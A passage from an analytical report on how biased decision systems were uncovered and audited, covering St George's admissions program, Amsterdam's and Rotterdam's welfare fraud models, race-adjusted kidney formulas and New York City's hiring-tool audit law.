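| Welfare checks in Rotterdam | 500 learned decision trees | Auditors questioned the inputs, and journalists later tested the model |
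| Kidney function tests | Short published formula | Doctors disputed an adjustment that anyone could see |
| Hiring software in New York City | Various commercial tools | A law requires employers to publish results by group |

### An admissions program that copied its selection panel

*A Blot on the Profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), an editorial in the *British Medical Journal*, describes a program that helped choose which applicants to interview at St George's Hospital Medical School in London. In the 1980s the school had about 12 applicants for each of its 150 places and interviewed about a quarter of them. Dr Franglen, a member of staff, wrote the program to reduce the work of selection and, the school hoped, to make the choices more consistent. The program followed a careful analysis of how staff made their choices, and by 1979 its scores correlated 90–95% with the selection panel's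 gradings. By 1982 it did all the initial selection.

The application form did not ask about race, so the program inferred it from each applicant's surname and place of birth. Women and people from racial minorities had a lower chance of an interview, whatever their academic record. Each year the school may have refused interviews to as many as 60 of its 2,000 applicants purely because of their sex or racial origin.

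Comparing the program's gradings with the panel's could not have exposed this bias, because the panel had it too. Closer agreement between them meant that the program reproduced the panel's discrimination more accurately.

A count of St George's students would have been just as misleading. About 12% had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School, so St George's looked better. Nobody could interpret either figure without knowing how many minority candidates had applied, and the application form had no question about race. The Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that investigated, therefore recommended adding one.

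Anyone who read the program could have found the step that inferred race. But many of the staff did not know what the program contained, and those who did failed to report the bias. Two senior lecturers, Dr Burke and Dr Collier, told the commission in December 1986, more than four years after the program had taken over the initial selection. Lowry and Macpherson don't explain how the two found out, so it is unclear from their account whether the lecturers read the code or noticed the bias in its results.

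The St George's case shows obstacles to scrutiny that experiments on readers leave out. Participants in those studies are asked to look at a model and risk nothing by criticising it. At St George's, nobody had a particular duty to read the program, and a person who objected would have been accusing colleagues of discrimination. The commission recommended that all staff involved in selection take responsibility for finding out what such a program contains, and that no one person have sole charge of any stage.

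The program may also have made the discrimination easier to prove, since it put the panel's habit into written instructions. According to Hansard (1988), the record of the British Parliament, the school accepted that the allegations were proven and revised its admissions procedures. It also offered places to three applicants it had rejected.

### Amsterdam's readable welfare model

Amsterdam tried to avoid this kind of failure with Smart Check, a model for deciding which welfare applications to investigate further. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports examined its code and results. Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a type of additive model. Its 15 inputs included the applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses, but not sex, nationality or age. The city also tried to leave out proxies such as postcodes. If an application scored above 0.56,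 an investigator could ask for bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home.

The readable design helped outsiders review the system. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes meetings between city staff and the Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and advocates. The council's feedback led the city to drop age as an input and reduce the total number of inputs. The council still opposed the project, partly because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

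The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. It then ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and staff reinvestigated the flagged ones without any consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports gives these results for the original model:

| Measure | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| False positive rate | 43.88% | 25.86% |
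| False discovery rate | 33.33% | 39.60% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 17.68% | 13.70% |

Three of the measures suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants. The false discovery rate suggests bias against Dutch applicants, because a flag on one of them was more likely to be a mistake. The figures imply that staff considered about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants and 47% of the Dutch ones worth investigating. With base rates that far apart, no imperfect model could have made all the measures equal across the two groups.

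The city chose to equalise the last measure in the table because officials wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Lighthouse Reports calls this measure the false positive share, which is the flag rate multiplied by the false discovery rate. By this measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch applicants. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely than women.

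### Reweighting the past cases

To correct the bias against migrants, the city gave some past cases more influence in training than others. In an invented example, the data contain 100 Western and 100 non-Western applicants, and investigators had judged 40 of the Western applicants and 60 of the non-Western applicants worth investigating.

| | Western | Non-Western |
|---|---|---|
| Worth investigating | 40 cases × 1.25 = 50 | 60 cases × 0.83 = 50 |
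| Not worth investigating | 60 cases × 0.83 = 50 | 40 cases × 1.25 = 50 |

After weighting, half of each group counts as worth investigating, so the model gains less in training from relying on inputs that stand in for nationality.

On the earlier applications, this nearly equalized the false positive share for Western and non-Western applicants. But the gap in false discovery rates grew substantially, and so did the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants. The city had not tested for bias against parents, and it did not try to correct the bias against men.

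Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that equal results for migrants as a whole could hide unfairness to migrant women, or to those in certain districts. The city went ahead, and its entry in the national Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, stated that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

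### Why nobody could read the reversal in the model

In 2023 the city used the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 new applications. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. The model also led to more investigations and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigating. In November the city official in charge of social affairs ended the pilot.

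The reweighting did not cause the reversal between men and women. The reweighted model had still wrongly flagged more men when the city ran it on the earlier applications. The pilot applied the same curves to different applicants.

A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose the model flags everyone who has had more than three addresses. Among the earlier applicants, 114 of every 1,000 men and 100 of every 1,000 women have had more than three addresses but submitted a correct application. The model is therefore 14% more likely to wrongly flag a man than a woman. Among the new applicants, the figures are 115 men and 140 women per 1,000, so it is 22% more likely to wrongly flag a woman. Understanding the address rule perfectly would not be enough to predict this change, because it depends on who applies.

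The investigators' judgements could also have changed. A flag counts as wrong only if an investigator finds nothing that needed checking, and the city admitted that staff had labelled past cases subjectively. If investigators became more lenient towards women's paperwork errors, more flags on women would count as wrong.

Chance is a third possibility. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 15% of all applicants, a 22% difference would mean it wrongly flagged about 16.5% of women and 13.5% of men. That three-point gap has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so it would not be statistically significant. If the model wrongly flagged 25% of all applicants, the same 22% difference would be significant. Lighthouse Reports does not identify a cause. It suggests that the threshold of 0.56 was too low, since more than half of the training cases were labelled as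 worth investigating, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of beneficiaries. A low threshold could explain the extra investigations but not why the bias changed direction.

Reading the model was still useful for other purposes, such as checking that it did not use nationality directly. But only new results could show how its errors were distributed among new applicants.

The city had also measured its caseworkers' bias, which few organisations do before they introduce a model. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, the same groups that fared worse in the pilot. When the city abandoned Smart Check, it went back to relying on the caseworkers. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the project, pointed out that this was also a decision to accept bias. Experiments that test only whether people distrust a biased model don't include the choice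 between that model and biased caseworkers.

### Testing Rotterdam's 500 trees

Rotterdam used a less readable model from 2017 to 2021 to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by their risk of fraud. The city investigated about 1,000 of the highest-ranked people each year. Lighthouse Reports obtained the 2020–2021 version, which used 315 inputs and added up the results of 500 decision trees. Scoring a person could involve up to nine questions per tree, or 4,500 in total. A reader could follow any single tree, but the score depended on all of them.

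The list of inputs alone raised concern. About 20 concerned language, and others recorded caseworkers' opinions, including comments on people's appearance. The Rotterdam Court of Audit had pointed to fluency in Dutch as an input that could lead to discrimination. According to an article published by the Rainforest Journalism Fund, the city paused the model in 2021 after external auditors warned that some of its data could produce biased results. In *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes argue that people could have identified the model's racial and gender biases before it went into use by examining its categories in light of Dutch welfare history.

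The journalists' tests support part of this argument. Reading the inputs gave good reasons for suspicion, but it could not show how much each one mattered. To measure that, the journalists made two copies of the training data, changed everyone to a man in one and to a woman in the other, and left the other inputs alone. They then ran the model on both copies. Paired prompts test language models in a similar way. The journalists counted people as high-risk if their scores would have been in the top 10% of the original data.

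Women were 1.25 times as likely as men to be flagged. When the journalists changed all the inputs that measured skill in Dutch, people with poor Dutch were 2.2 times as likely to be flagged as those with good Dutch. Being single had little effect, although someone reading the list of inputs might have been just as worried about it.

The journalists also compared actual groups in the data, and the results differed from those they got by changing one input at a time. Parents were overrepresented in the high-risk group by a factor of almost 1.7. When the journalists changed only the number of children, the figure for people with one child was 1.09. Most of the overrepresentation therefore seems to have come from other inputs associated with being a parent, such as past relationships. By contrast, women's average scores were 0.01 higher than men's in the actual data but almost 0.02 higher when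 only sex changed, so other differences between men and women had hidden part of the model's direct reliance on sex.

Combinations of characteristics had much larger effects. The journalists gave everyone in one copy of the data the characteristics of a migrant mother and everyone in another those of a single Dutch man. The model was more than five times as likely to flag people in the first copy. Some of the combinations may be unrealistic, such as a person over 60 with a young child. Because the model had been trained on the same data the journalists used to test it, they repeated their tests on artificial data designed to resemble the original and got mostly similar results.

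Age was by far the model's most important input, and younger people got higher suspicion scores. The training data may explain this pattern. It included only 52 people under 27, when a representative sample would have included about 880, so the model had learned the pattern from very few examples.

Rotterdam's code contained a script for checking whether the model flagged some groups too often, but the city confirmed that staff had not used it. Other internal tests found bias, and the city changed the inputs four times without removing it. The city accepted the journalists' overall findings.

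### A racial adjustment in plain view

Outsiders needed years to obtain the Rotterdam model, but doctors could read the formulas for estimating kidney function in medical journals. The formulas use the level of creatinine, a waste product, in a blood sample to estimate how much blood the kidneys filter. *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation* (Mohottige, Olabisi and Boulware, 2023) traces how race became part of the calculation.

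An influential formula from 1999 multiplied the result by 1.21 if the patient was Black. Its successor in 2009 used 1.159:

$$\text{reported value} = \text{estimate from creatinine, age and sex} \times \begin{cases} 1.159 & \text{if the patient is Black} \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In the United States, doctors may refer patients for a kidney transplant when the value falls to about 20. Suppose a white patient and a Black patient have the same creatinine level, age and sex, and the formula gives 18 for both before any adjustment. The reported value is 18 for the white patient and 20.9 for the Black patient, who has to wait until the unadjusted value falls to 17.3 for the reported value to reach 20.

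Anyone could work this out with a calculator, but kidney specialists did not formally review the adjustment until 2020. It was hard to question because it looked like medical knowledge. The reason given for it in 1999, when the formula was published, was that Black people have greater muscle mass on average, which would raise their creatinine levels. As with MYCIN's rule about tetracycline, a reader had to look outside the formula to judge whether that reason was sound.

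Some evidence supported the adjustment. In the data used for the 2009 formula, measured kidney function averaged 15.9% higher in Black participants than in others with the same creatinine, age and sex. Some specialists regarded removing the adjustment as an unscientific concession to campaigners.

Mohottige and colleagues answer that nobody had established what caused this difference, that diet could be a factor, and that the studies cited on muscle mass had serious flaws. Staff in the 1999 study had assigned race by looking at people's skin colour. The multiplier also performed poorly in several African populations and overestimated kidney function in two groups of people of African ancestry in Europe. The European result is the strongest evidence against the multiplier, which should have worked in those groups if it reflected a biological trait shared by Black people everywhere.

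*Prevalence of Chronic Kidney Disease Among Black Individuals in the US* estimates that removing one small rule, the multiplier in the 2009 formula, would classify about 981,000 more Black adults as having the disease, raising the proportion from 5.8% to 10.4%.

American transplant centres had to stop using race in the eGFR calculation in July 2022, and from January 2023 they had to restore lost waiting time. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* (Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues, 2026) reports the results at a large hospital in Illinois. Of 274 Black patients whom the national transplant network had identified as candidates for a correction, 109 got time back, an average of 2.7 years each. Nine had died, and another 104 got nothing because the hospital could not find old test results that would have qualified them. Correcting the formula took one line, but restoring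 waiting time required records scattered among clinics and laboratories.

### What New York's hiring audits have produced

All these cases relied on someone choosing to investigate. New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, instead requires employers to commission a yearly bias audit of certain automated hiring tools and publish a summary. *Null Compliance* (2024) calls it the world's first law to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms.

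The auditor does not have to examine how a tool works. For a tool that selects applicants, the main result is the *impact ratio*:

$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{group's selection rate}}{\text{selection rate of the most selected group}}$$

If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, women advance at 0.8 times the rate of men. US regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but the New York law sets no minimum.

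For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues searched for every audit published up to November 2024. The search took hundreds of hours because the city kept no central list. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. Companies without a published audit did not necessarily break the law, since employers have wide latitude to decide whether it applies to their software.

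In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All of these involved race, or race combined with sex. The law therefore brought possible discrimination to public attention, but the figures are hard to interpret.

Missing information about applicants is the most common problem, affecting 83% of the audits. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, which gives a ratio of 0.9, but another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If all 50 were women, the ratio would fall to 0.6 if none of them advanced, while women would do better than men if all of them did. Gerchick and colleagues calculated such limits and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8 in the worst case. When they assumed that applicants with missing information resembled the others, the figure was 28%.

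The required measure may also miss disparities in whom an employer chooses to interview. For tools that score people, auditors report the share of each group that scored above the median. Suppose half of 1,000 men and half of 1,000 women do, so the ratio of the two shares is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 100 people and 80 of them are men, women are a quarter as likely as men to get an interview.

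The law lets auditors pool data from several employers, so a company can publish an audit that includes little or none of its own hiring data. Reports posted by JetBlue, Pfizer and two other companies seem to contain some of the same results. Auditors may use test data if there is too little real data. In some cases the test data were randomly generated scores, which provide no information about the tool's effect on applicants.

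The New York State Comptroller published the latest official review of how New York City enforces its AI hiring law in December 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the review's findings for the two years to June 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection checked 32 companies' published audits and identified one problem. The comptroller's staff checked the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems. They also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, and 75% never reached the department. The comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", and the department agreed to most of the recommended changes.

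Enforcement may become stricter. *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, reports that the department has more money and staff and a new research and analytics division. It advises companies to make a list of their automated hiring tools. But stricter enforcement would not fix the measures, and an employer can comply fully with the law while publishing an uninformative audit.

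### Data that only the operator has

Auditors of working systems often have to rely on the organisation they are checking. European privacy law prevented Amsterdam from sharing individual records, so Lighthouse Reports designed tests that the city ran on its own computers. The city returned totals for applicants split in eight separate ways, such as into men and women or Dutch and non-Dutch. The journalists couldn't tell from these totals how the model treated migrant women, the kind of group de Zwart had worried about. They also had to trust the city's numbers. They saw no sign of manipulation, but the city could not fully reproduce its own earlier results.

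Uncertain labels are harder to overcome. Researchers who plant a bias know the right answers, whereas Rotterdam knew only what its investigators had found. Its fraud label included honest mistakes. Some people in the data had come to the city's attention through anonymous tips, and others through campaigns that targeted particular groups, such as young men in one neighbourhood. A group could therefore have a high recorded fraud rate because investigators had checked its members more often. Rotterdam also did not give the journalists the labels, so they could show that the model flagged women more often, but not whether it was wrong about them more often.

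The known cases are also a poor sample. They came to light because somebody spoke up, measured the results or released the files, and the number of biased systems that nobody noticed is unknown. The cases therefore can't establish whether bias stays hidden longer in rules than in learned models. None of them involves a neural network, except possibly some of New York's hiring tools.

Only Rotterdam, among dozens of public bodies, gave Lighthouse Reports its model, and it released the training data by accident, in the code behind some charts. In *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms*, Feathers contrasts this with Michigan, where an automated system wrongly denied unemployment benefits to tens of thousands of people. Ten years after the system launched, a lawyer for some of them still did not know whether he had seen the actual algorithm.
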